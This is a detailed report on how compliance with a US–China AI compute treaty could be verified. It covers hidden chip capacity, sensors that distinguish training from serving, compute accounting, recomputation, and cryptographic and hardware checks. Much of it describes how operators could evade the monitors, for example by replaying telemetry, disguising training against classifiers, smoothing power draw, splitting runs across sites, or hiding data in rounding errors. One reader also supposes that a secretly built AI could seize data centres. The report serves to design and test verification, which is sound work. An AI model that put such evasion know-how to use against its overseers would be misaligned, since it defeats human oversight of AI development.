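The most detailed public attempt to estimate hidden computing capacity is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In its "Plan A", which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until 2040, move almost all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, and control the supply of new chips. Because neither side trusts the other, *AI 2040* estimates how much computing capacity China could withhold.

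Their estimate assumes that China diverts chips competently, starting a year before the deal begins, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. Under those conditions, they think China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75% of the roughly 200 million that the world has at the start of 2029 in the scenario.

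Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, says in his Astral Codex Ten summary, *Introducing Plan A*, that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help to trace the rest. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the plan's own range, so it is closer to a bad case than to the plan's central estimate. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview about the plan, report that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that states could declare.

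Even these small shares are large amounts relative to a 10^26 FLOP cap. The table uses the example cluster's rate, at which 32,000 H100s take 90 days to reach the cap, and assumes that all of the hidden chips can work on one task.

| Hidden capacity in Plan A | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low end of the range (0.1%) | 200,000 | About 14 days |
| Covert project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | About 6 days |
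| Median estimate | 1.5 million | About 2 days |
| High end of the range (1.4%) | 2.8 million | About 1 day |

The median hidden project would be as large as Colossus 2. That guess is plausible, given that smugglers had probably brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. A treaty with a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP could therefore fail even if verifiers found 99% of all chips.

Plan A expresses less concern because it applies a different test, which is whether a covert project could overtake everyone else. In its scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents do AI research in the open. A covert project with 500,000 would have about 1/200 of that computing power. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's calculation that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

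The estimate's range covers what China could divert without getting clearly caught at the time, but the median of 1.5 million leaves out the chance that the United States discovers the project later. Taking both into account, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project stays hidden and moves fast enough to win at less than 10%. It expects better lie detectors and monitoring technology to make a long-running project much harder to keep secret by 2040, though these tools still need a lot of work.

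"Unambiguous" is also a demanding standard, and the United States might have strong suspicions for years without meeting it. In a related point about deterrence, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the plan, argues that radar can clearly show a nuclear missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether another country's AI work had become dangerous.

Several readers disputed the assumption that computing capacity decides the race. One argued, in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, that researchers could discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case 1% of the world's chips would be more than enough. The authors replied that Plan A includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress. They also want permitted progress to come mainly from adding chips, because algorithms, unlike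 chips, leak to covert projects. This is a sensible way to limit the problem, but the decade-long estimate still depends on nobody finding such an algorithm.

Another reader proposed destroying the chip supply chain, including the factories and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The reader estimated that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years, while most hidden chips would wear out after about five. The authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. They mainly worried that 100,000 hidden chips, which give little advantage in a world with hundreds of millions of others, might give a large one in a world with almost none. The reader answered that the abundance in Plan A is dangerous too, since a secretly developed AI could take over some of the large data centres and robot factories that would already exist.

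The authors argue that a covert project isn't worth attempting with less than a 10% chance of victory. A commenter on their project's blog objected that China might see slowing the United States as a gain in itself, and could sign the deal and run a covert project whether or not it succeeded. A state that reasons this way would care less about its odds of winning than about the odds and consequences of getting caught.

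## What can sensors show about the work done in a known data centre?

Once a state has declared a data centre and inspectors have counted its chips, the verifier knows where the 32,000 chips are but not what they are doing. Watching the site's internet traffic wouldn't help much because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the exchanges between chips that are typical of training stay on the internal network. The verifier therefore needs sensors inside the data centre, or at least on the power and data cables that lead into it.

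### Why training and serving leave different traces

A model that serves users only runs forwards, taking in text and producing the next token. Training adds a backward pass to work out the corrections to the parameters. Because of this extra arithmetic, training uses about three times as much energy per token as serving, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). After the backward pass, the chips update the parameters, which mostly means moving numbers in and out of memory, so their power draw dips briefly. Training also takes up more memory because the chips store the corrections alongside the parameters.

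During training, the chips in a large cluster compute at the same time and then exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about one second in which the chips draw roughly 30% less power during the exchange than while computing. Serving has no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the chips keep switching between reading prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and generating tokens, which is limited by memory speed.

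Training differs most from serving users in its network traffic. During training, copies of the model on different groups of chips have to share their corrections to the model's parameters after every step. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project supervised by MIRI, uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of corrections takes up 1.3 terabytes. If a step takes 10 seconds, each group of chips has to send about 130 gigabytes per second and receive as much. Copies that are serving users don't need to share anything with each other. A group of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens per second, would send only about 1.4 megabytes of text per second, roughly 100,000 times less.

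### Chip telemetry

AI chips already report their power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such readings once a second from nine types of Nvidia chip. Their 1,404 runs covered training, serving and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell training from everything else.

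The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on a set of runs that included 421 in which the researchers disguised training. It made no errors on undisguised work, and when the researchers withheld all examples of work on one type of chip, it was still at least 99.4% accurate on that type.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises that a dishonest operator might use, then retrained the classifier to catch them. They tried 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chips down, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing training with serving. The classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy against families missing from its training examples, except in the last round, when the evader could study its inner workings. One trick was to run a copy of the classifier alongside the hidden work and train only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. Accuracy against unfamiliar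 disguises of this kind was between 43% and 87%.

Disguised training was easier to detect when it ran on several chips at once, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. This result matters more for a treaty because no large run fits on one chip, but the tests used at most eight. False alarms are a bigger problem at scale. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training, so if the whole example cluster were serving users, about 1,000 of its chips would be wrongly flagged at any moment. A verifier would have to ignore scattered alarms and look for thousands of chips that appeared to be training together.

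All these results depend on the readings being genuine. An operator who controls the software could record a chip's readings while it serves users and replay them while it trains a model. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari would require chips that protect and sign their readings, and monitoring software that the operator can't replace. They consider the remaining problem one of hardware security.

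### Power and electromagnetic sensors

A verifier's own sensor doesn't depend on the chip's reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The probe detects the current's magnetic field, which they sampled ten million times a second in five-second recordings. From 930 recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

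They then made 680 recordings of disguised training. Their classifier detected three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time without having been trained on that disguise. The fourth disguise was to train only a small add-on to the model (a method known as LoRA), in short bursts between long stretches of serving. The classifier detected this one 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, but at least 98% of the time when Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule based on the brief power dip of the parameter update. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

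Both classifiers need examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tests a method that records only the work the operator has declared, then raises an alarm at anything that looks different. With 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared serving, typically within three seconds. It also raises an alarm at harmless work that the operator forgot to declare, so an alarm would be a reason to ask questions.

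The weak point is the original recording, because the operator's chips have to produce it. When Kimpson included about 90 seconds of training in the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training. It showed no sign of a fault, and a simple test wouldn't have exposed one because the monitor still recognised ordinary training. A verifier would have to supervise the recording closely. Kimpson used a single small model, but every declared type of work needs its own recording, so supervision could take a lot of effort at a company serving dozens of models.

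Because fitting a probe to each of 32,000 chips would also be laborious, Kimpson and colleagues examined what a single meter on a whole data centre's power supply could detect. Their program searches the readings for the rhythm of training and tracks changes in its speed. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

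The best way to hide was to vary the amount of work in each training step. The strongest version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute periods, but after a full day the program had caught 87% of such runs. Varying the work also made learning less efficient, and in a test with a small model, the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. If that held for large models, a developer would need 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that normally takes 10^26.

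These results come from simulated power data, because measurements from whole data centres are proprietary. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm in the power draw. Even an honest operator might install them to protect the grid. The verifier would then need a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

### Network taps

A network tap copies or fingerprints the data that passes through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every data link between a data centre and the outside world. Their design works as follows:

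1. The tap computes a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the data itself.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility.
4. The facility checks that the declared work really produces that data (recomputation, which the next section explains).

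As with the spot checks on chips, a few thousand random checks would very probably expose an operator who had falsified 0.1% of the records, however much traffic there was.

An operator could try to smuggle information past the taps, for example by varying the delay between packets or using spare fields in their headers. The device prevents both by retiming the packets and rewriting those fields. The operator also needs to know that the tap isn't leaking the operator's secrets, so Cankaya and colleagues propose splitting the optical fibre that carries the hashes, which would let the operator see every bit the verifier receives. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya adds that a tap could be simple enough for both sides to inspect physically if it only collected evidence and left the analysis to other machines.

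This is still a design, with no experimental results. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a complete system of this kind, aims to keep the system's cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. It also assumes constant monitoring of the building, its cabling and everyone who enters, because one unnoticed cable would defeat the taps.

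Taps at the edge of a site make it hard to get a finished model out or to use it from outside. A state could still train a forbidden model inside the site and remove it on the day the state left the treaty. Taps between the chips could detect the training, but Baker and colleagues list the analysis of that traffic as an unsolved problem, and the strongest versions of these taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

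### Limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips

A verifier could also make large-scale training impractical by capping the traffic between groups of chips. Each group could still serve users on its own, but the groups couldn't share corrections fast enough to train one large model together.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a limit on data traffic between servers, using two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between them, while serving text sent about 10 kilobytes. They set the limit at 1 megabyte per second. Image generation came closest to the limit, peaking at about 700 kilobytes. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded it, so a real system would need an exception for that.

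They also tried DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow connections, in which each server trains alone for many steps before the two exchange results. With an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still produced bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, far above the limit. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, one full exchange at 1 megabyte per second would take more than 15 days, so a 90-day run could fit only five. Better compression would make evasion easier, and nobody knows how far developers can reduce this traffic.

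A cap between groups doesn't prevent training inside one group. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP this hardly matters, because 72 chips at the example cluster's speed would need about 110 years to reach it. LoRA and reinforcement learning, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test, are more worrying. LoRA changes few parameters, so it has few corrections to share. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, consists largely of generating text, so much of its traffic may look like serving.

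Their prototype runs as software on the operator's own machines, and they concede that its reports would be trivial to falsify. A rival state would need a physical limiter. They report that Amodo, a hardware firm, has built a prototype that uses separate network processors.

### What an operator could falsify, and what could leak

| Method | Could the operator falsify it? | New hardware | What it might reveal about the model |
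| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip telemetry | Yes, by inventing or replaying readings | None to collect readings, new chip features to trust them | Possibly its rough size, from memory use |
| External power sensors | Not the reading, but the operator can reshape the work or add batteries | Probes or meters, which fit existing sites | Possibly its design, if the sensor is fast and close to the chip |
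| Network taps | Only by hiding data in the traffic or using a cable without a tap | New devices made from existing parts | Nothing beyond hashes, if the taps work as designed |
| Bandwidth limits | Yes, in the software version | Physical limiters | Weak clues from the amount and timing of traffic |

Developers have good reason to worry about sensitive probes. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers recovered the structure and even the parameters of neural networks from physical signals such as electromagnetic emissions. A slow meter for the whole building would reveal much less, because it blends the signals of thousands of chips. A treaty could require the verifier's fast sensors to keep their raw data on site and send out only an alarm, but both sides would then have to trust the computer that triggers it.

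### Compute accounting

So far the sensors have mostly shown what kind of work the chips are doing. For compute accounting, the verifier needs to know how much of it they did:

32,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP per year

A run of 10^26 FLOP is a quarter of that, so a 25% error could conceal it. An operator could create such an error by understating how efficiently the chips work. The example assumes that they reach 40% of their peak speed. If the operator reported 30%, which wouldn't look unusual, the declared work would come to 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the other 10^26 would go undeclared. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency as an unsolved problem.

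Every operation uses energy, so a data centre's power draw gives some indication of how much computation it is doing, but the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules for the same kind of 16-bit operation on an A100, depending mainly on the numbers that the chip was multiplying. An operator could run the declared work at the low end of this range and use the energy saved for hidden work, because the verifier would have to allow for the high end.

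Kimpson and colleagues calculated the maximum amount of hidden computation that a power reading could not rule out, as a share of the chip's theoretical peak performance. The example cluster's peak is about 10^27 FLOP per year. The table applies their results to this cluster, although they measured individual A100s and don't claim that the figures hold for a whole data centre.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of peak | In the example cluster, per year |
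| --- | --- | --- |
| Total energy and the declared number format | 116% | 1.2 × 10^27 operations |
| Also the chips' clock speed and the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| Also that hidden work costs as much energy as the language-model calculations they tested | 7.1% | 7 × 10^25 |
| Also that the chips never drop to their lowest idle power | 5.9% | 6 × 10^25 |

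The first figure exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. It falls to 66% if the hidden work has to use a 16-bit format. This limit is a worst case that a real operator might not reach. In an actual test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of peak, but they used 8-bit arithmetic, which they don't consider a realistic way to train a frontier model from scratch.

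Even under the strictest assumptions, the hidden work could exceed 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the level at which each check should trigger under Baker and colleagues' safety margin. Some of those assumptions are also hard to justify. A power meter can't measure clock speed, and without knowing the clock speed, re-running the declared work barely improves on the first figure. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the servers might detect the clock speed from the servers' electromagnetic emissions, but they haven't tested one.

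At a site like Colossus 2, the accounting would have to be far more exact, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would use only about 0.5% of the site's annual capacity.

### Training spread over several sites

An operator could also divide a run among several declared data centres. Four sites with 8,000 chips each would do a total of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but each site would do 2.5 × 10^25, half the amount that should trigger a check there. Rahman and Tajdari describe how cloud customers could similarly split a run between providers to stay below a reporting threshold. To detect this, every provider has to recognise training on its own chips, and somebody has to add up the results.

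The sites would have to exchange corrections, but ordinary long-distance links could carry them. With DiLoCo, if the sites exchanged corrections every 500 steps and each step took 10 seconds, they would have about 83 minutes between exchanges. A link of 100 gigabits per second could send DeepSeek-R1's 1.3 terabytes in less than two minutes.

A limit on total traffic wouldn't necessarily reveal this exchange, which averages about 270 megabytes per second over the 83 minutes. Serving users can produce more traffic than that at the edge of a site. Cankaya and colleagues note that each token may travel with about 200 bytes of packaging, so if another 8,000 chips at the site each served 1,000 tokens per second, they would send out about 1.6 gigabytes per second. A tap that hashes the traffic would be more likely to reveal the exchange, since the operator would later have to explain what the data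 was.

Taps would create a storage problem for honest developers who train across several sites, because the developers would have to keep all the data the taps had hashed. Sharing corrections at every step would produce more than 11 petabytes a day from each site. DiLoCo would reduce this to about 23 terabytes.

Power meters should still detect training at each site, because the chips there would keep training in step with one another. If several sites also paused at the same moments to exchange results, that would suggest they were training one model. Newer versions of DiLoCo can exchange results in the background while training continues, so those shared pauses might not appear.

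## How can a declared training run be checked without exposing the model?

Power meters can show that 32,000 chips spent 90 days training, but not what they trained or on which data. A verifier can check those details through recomputation, which means re-running a small random sample of the work. To protect the model, the re-run takes place on machines that report only whether the check passed. Repeating the whole run would require another 32,000 chips for another 90 days and would leave the verifier with a copy of the prover's model.

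### From stolen models to arms control

The method comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed it as a way for developers to prove that a stolen model was theirs. The developer saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and records the data used between them. A verifier can then pick two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training from the first and see whether it leads to the second. A thief has only the finished model, and Jia and colleagues argued that faking the rest of the record would take at least as much work as training.

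Other researchers soon found a counterexample. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) then presented forgeries that took even less computation and worked under a range of settings. It concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea to treaties. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every run, with its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the developer would have to show that each snapshot came from a run with a transcript. An undeclared run would leave snapshots with no matching transcript. The snapshots tie the transcripts to physical chips, but many chips already in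 use lack the security features to produce them reliably.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways to check what data a model was trained on. Models briefly do unusually well on text they have just seen, so a verifier can test whether a checkpoint shows this effect on the data the developer says came right before it. The developer also commits in advance to a random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a run. These checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

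### How a re-run works

1. **Commit.** As training proceeds, the prover hashes the checkpoints, data and code. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left, called the root of a Merkle tree. The verifier receives only the root, which stops the prover from changing any of the files later. With 8,000 checkpoints, the prover needs only 13 further hashes to show that a particular one belongs to the tree.
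2. **Draw.** The verifier picks segments of the run at random. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientific claims about training, the random numbers come from a source that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the next block of a blockchain. The prover therefore can't prepare only the segments that the verifier will check.
3. **Re-run.** Trusted machines load the checkpoint at the start of each segment and repeat the training. For this they need more than the data and code. *OVIG* (2026), another checking scheme, also records the random seeds, the order of the data, the learning-rate schedule (how large a correction the model makes at each step) and the number format.
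4. **Compare.** The machines measure how far their result is from the committed one. *SciCheck* divides this by the distance that the parameters moved during the segment:

error = distance from re-run result to committed result ÷ distance from start to committed result

The error is close to zero if the prover computed the segment as declared, and large if the prover used other data or never computed the segment.

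If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, the chance that *n* random checks miss all of them is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, this chance is about 5%, as in the search for missing chips.

How much work these 300 checks take depends on how often the prover saves a checkpoint. Suppose the example run trains a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B for 90 days at 10 seconds per step, or about 778,000 steps. One copy of such a model takes up about 810 gigabytes, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

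| Checkpoint saved every | Storage for the whole run | Share of the run in 300 segments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 630 petabytes | 0.04% |
| 100 steps | 6.3 petabytes | 3.9% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.63 petabytes | 39% |

With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the re-runs would occupy about 1,200 chips for 90 days. The storage figures cover only the parameters, but restarting training exactly also requires the optimiser's running averages of past corrections, which take up several times more space.

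The prover can avoid most of this storage if the verifier draws samples during the run. In *SciCheck*, the prover keeps the segments that the verifier has drawn and deletes the others. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping only the last 100 steps, which would take 81 terabytes. But in the example those steps cover 17 minutes, so the verifier would have to issue challenges quickly.

Three hundred checks are plenty to enforce a cap on FLOP, because a prover who falsifies less than 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run can't hide much computation that way. They are much less useful for detecting small changes. A prover who put forbidden data in a single 100-step segment would have a 96% chance of escaping detection.

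In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tried to narrow this gap in experiments on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their system takes a compact fingerprint of the parameters after every step and replays 1% of the steps. A cheat can't evade the fingerprint by changing only a few parameters, and larger changes are easier to catch in a replay. The system almost always detected training text that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The statistical test by Choi and colleagues couldn't reliably detect added text.

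Training the largest model took at most 19% longer with the system running, which is a good result, but the test used two chips rather than 32,000. The fast version also depends on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't forge. A treaty verifier shouldn't accept that assumption, even if an academic conference might, because a state could have its best hackers work on the program.

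### Why an honest re-run may not match

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With four significant digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1,000, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1,001. An AI chip divides sums of thousands of terms among many small processors, and the order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of inputs the chip handles together (the batch size). Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so tiny differences can build up.

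A tolerance allows for these differences but also makes some cheating possible. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) warns that a prover could hide messages in the rounding errors or add undeclared work to a batch.

Cankaya found that much of the apparent randomness is avoidable, at least when a model is serving users. Standard software gave bit-for-bit identical results as long as the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among chips stayed the same. The exceptions were a few routines in which processors add numbers to the same total in no fixed order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. A verifier therefore wouldn't need the same chips as the prover, though the program is slow.

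Training is harder to check. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that repeated training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. The method calculates with extra precision, rounds the intermediate results and records which way the original run rounded values near a rounding boundary, so that the repeat can round them the same way. The largest model tested had only 117 million parameters.

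Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Larger runs often split individual layers of the model among several chips, and the repeatable settings currently reduce the bandwidth for communication between those chips by 64% to 89%. The researchers think fixing this will require new software. Until then, a verifier of a 10^26 FLOP run would probably have to accept approximate matches.

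### A sealed room with three computers

Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, gives the most complete recent design for carrying out the re-runs without leaking the model. When the verifier challenges some of the hashes from the network taps, the prover takes the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre.

The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Optical splitters copy all inputs to each cluster and let both sides see every output. A splitter is little more than two glass fibres fused together, so both sides can inspect it. If the clusters agree that the work is genuine and within the rules, only that verdict leaves the room.

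*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar principle to outsourced AI work. A customer gives the same job to several untrusted computers and is guaranteed the right result if at least one of them is honest. When the customers are rival states, each computer also has access to secret data, so the room must prevent a dishonest machine from leaking that data as well as from corrupting the result.

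Even a domestic AI chip may be too complex for a government to trust completely. Cankaya proposes giving each side a simple trusted device that uses fast, untrusted chips for calculations. The device sends them the inputs but not the claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't just repeat it.

The prover fails outright if it can't produce data that matches the committed hash. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different result, or if the three clusters disagree, the two sides have to investigate, because the mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. A dishonest verifier could cause faults on purpose to leak secrets one bit at a time, so the parties would need to agree on a maximum number of faults.

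In the discussion under the draft, one reader argued that exact replay would require developers to re-engineer all their software, including parts they can't change. Cankaya answered that exact results are already normal when models serve users. The reader accepted this but maintained that training is different. Cankaya recommends starting with checks on serving, and testing finished models until verification of training is ready.

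Engineers have started to build parts of such a system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. DiFR tests whether a declared model produced a text, allowing for small rounding differences. It processes the whole text at once, which is much faster than generating it again token by token. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a separate test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to break verification methods and publishes its results even when a method fails.

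### What a match leaves open

If all 300 segments match, the verifier can be fairly confident that the declared data and code lead from each checkpoint to the next. But the prover might have started with a model that a hidden cluster had already trained, and recorded everything after that honestly. The verifier therefore also has to check that the initial parameters came from the committed random seed.

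Even if a re-run matches the declared training, the verifier still needs compute accounting to check what else the chips were doing. A re-run also can't establish where the training text came from. A forbidden model at another site could have written it, passing on some of its abilities to a model whose own training stayed within the limit.

The declared work may also break the rules openly. Cankaya's design includes AI agents that search the sampled data for violations without showing it to human inspectors. Several readers worried that if the agents often raised false alarms, a cheating state could hide real violations among them, and the verifier might start ignoring the warnings.

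### Confidential computing

Confidential computing could make most of the re-runs unnecessary. A processor with this feature encrypts the data it is working on and hashes the software as it loads. It then signs a report of what it is running, using a key the manufacturer built in, a process called attestation. The user can compare the report with the software both sides agreed on.

Signatures can link several reports in a chain. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), one signature covers the model, another covers each private input, and a third covers the output and the earlier signatures. If the model or an input changes, the later signatures no longer match. A similar chain for training could link the code and data to each checkpoint.

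The technology is already on sale, but it requires trust in the company that designed the chip, its factory and its handling of the keys. It would be hard for China to trust Nvidia that much, or for the United States to trust Huawei. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May meeting of more than 100 verification researchers and engineers, adds that current versions give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Under a treaty, the prover would have the chips in its own building for years. The report also describes the technology as impractical for large-scale training of the most powerful models, whose parameters take up several terabytes.

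Confidential computing could still help check samples of a training run. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer re-runs selected blocks of training inside a protected processor. The customer compares hashes to check that nobody altered the records, then checks that the numbers match within a tolerance, which shows that the provider did the calculation correctly. Only the sampled blocks have to fit on the protected hardware.

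### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets somebody show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The prover turns the calculation into a large set of equations and commits to all the intermediate results. The verifier then asks random questions, and if any of the equations is false, the answers will almost certainly reveal it. For example, the two sides can check a sum of a billion terms by halving the problem 30 times, with a new random question each time, so the verifier never has to add up all the terms.

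Checking a proof often takes seconds or less, but producing one is very slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected the reported costs:

- To prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens correctly took one A100 chip about 13 minutes.
- To prove one LoRA training step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters took two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.
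- The company Attestable reported 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with 31 billion parameters that was serving a single user.

Proofs for serving seem to be getting fast enough for real use, while proofs for training are far behind, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the systems offer different levels of security. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, whereas proofs can involve whole numbers of up to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate result. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, this adds up to 2.9 terabytes of memory, so the job can run on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

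Proving only a random sample of training steps makes the computation more manageable. If proofs of full training steps also took 1,000 times as long as the steps, 300 of them would add 39% to the computation of the example run, which is a lot but possible. However, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that a proof takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the training it covers. At that rate, 300 proofs would need as much computation as 193 complete runs.

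Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid most of this. In their design, the prover commits to hashes of selected intermediate results during training. When the verifier challenges a step, the prover re-runs it on ordinary AI chips, and the proof program checks only random parts of the result against those hashes. They estimate that the preparations would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. The estimate excludes the cost of making the proofs. They expect a working demonstration to take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029.

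Their design would also check the same 16-bit arithmetic that the chips perform, whereas existing proofs cover a version of the model converted to whole numbers. They haven't built it yet and list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training at several sites or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and many frontier runs involve at least one of these.

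Zero-knowledge proofs may not hide everything a developer wants to protect. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the verifier has to know which calculation the proof covers, which exposes the training method, often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the description of the model and its training private too, which makes the proof more complicated.

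### A data centre that both sides trust

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues proposed that rival states create a data centre that both have verified. It would analyse confidential evidence without revealing it, while simple, single-purpose devices in ordinary data centres monitored the AI chips. They think states can't yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort.

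With a joint centre, the verifier would not have to trust hundreds of sealed rooms, and the centre would be easier to guard. But if it were outside the prover's sites, the prover would have to send secret data there, and a single break-in could expose the models of several companies.

The bigger disagreement is over whether two rivals can trust the same processor. Cankaya advises researchers to give jointly trusted processors a very low priority. In nuclear arms control, 30 years of work on jointly trusted electronics produced only very simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a factory can plant a flaw by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon. This leaves the visible circuit unchanged, and the flaw is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Harack and colleagues' simple monitoring devices seem more achievable than a data centre of jointly trusted AI chips.

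| Method | Who has to trust which hardware | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed room | Each side trusts its own computer, and both trust the optical parts and the walls | Exact replay of large training runs |
| Confidential computing | Both trust the chip maker and its keys, and the verifier trusts that nobody has tampered with the chips | Physical attacks and very large models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The verifier needs no trusted computer at the prover's site to check a proof, but does need trusted taps or other evidence that the work ran on the declared chips | Cost of making the proofs |
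| Joint data centre | Both trust the same computers | Ruling out hidden flaws in complex chips |

### What if the developer publishes everything?

A developer that doesn't need to keep its model secret can avoid most of these difficulties. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They published its parameters, training data and code, so outsiders can study how they made it without using a secure room.

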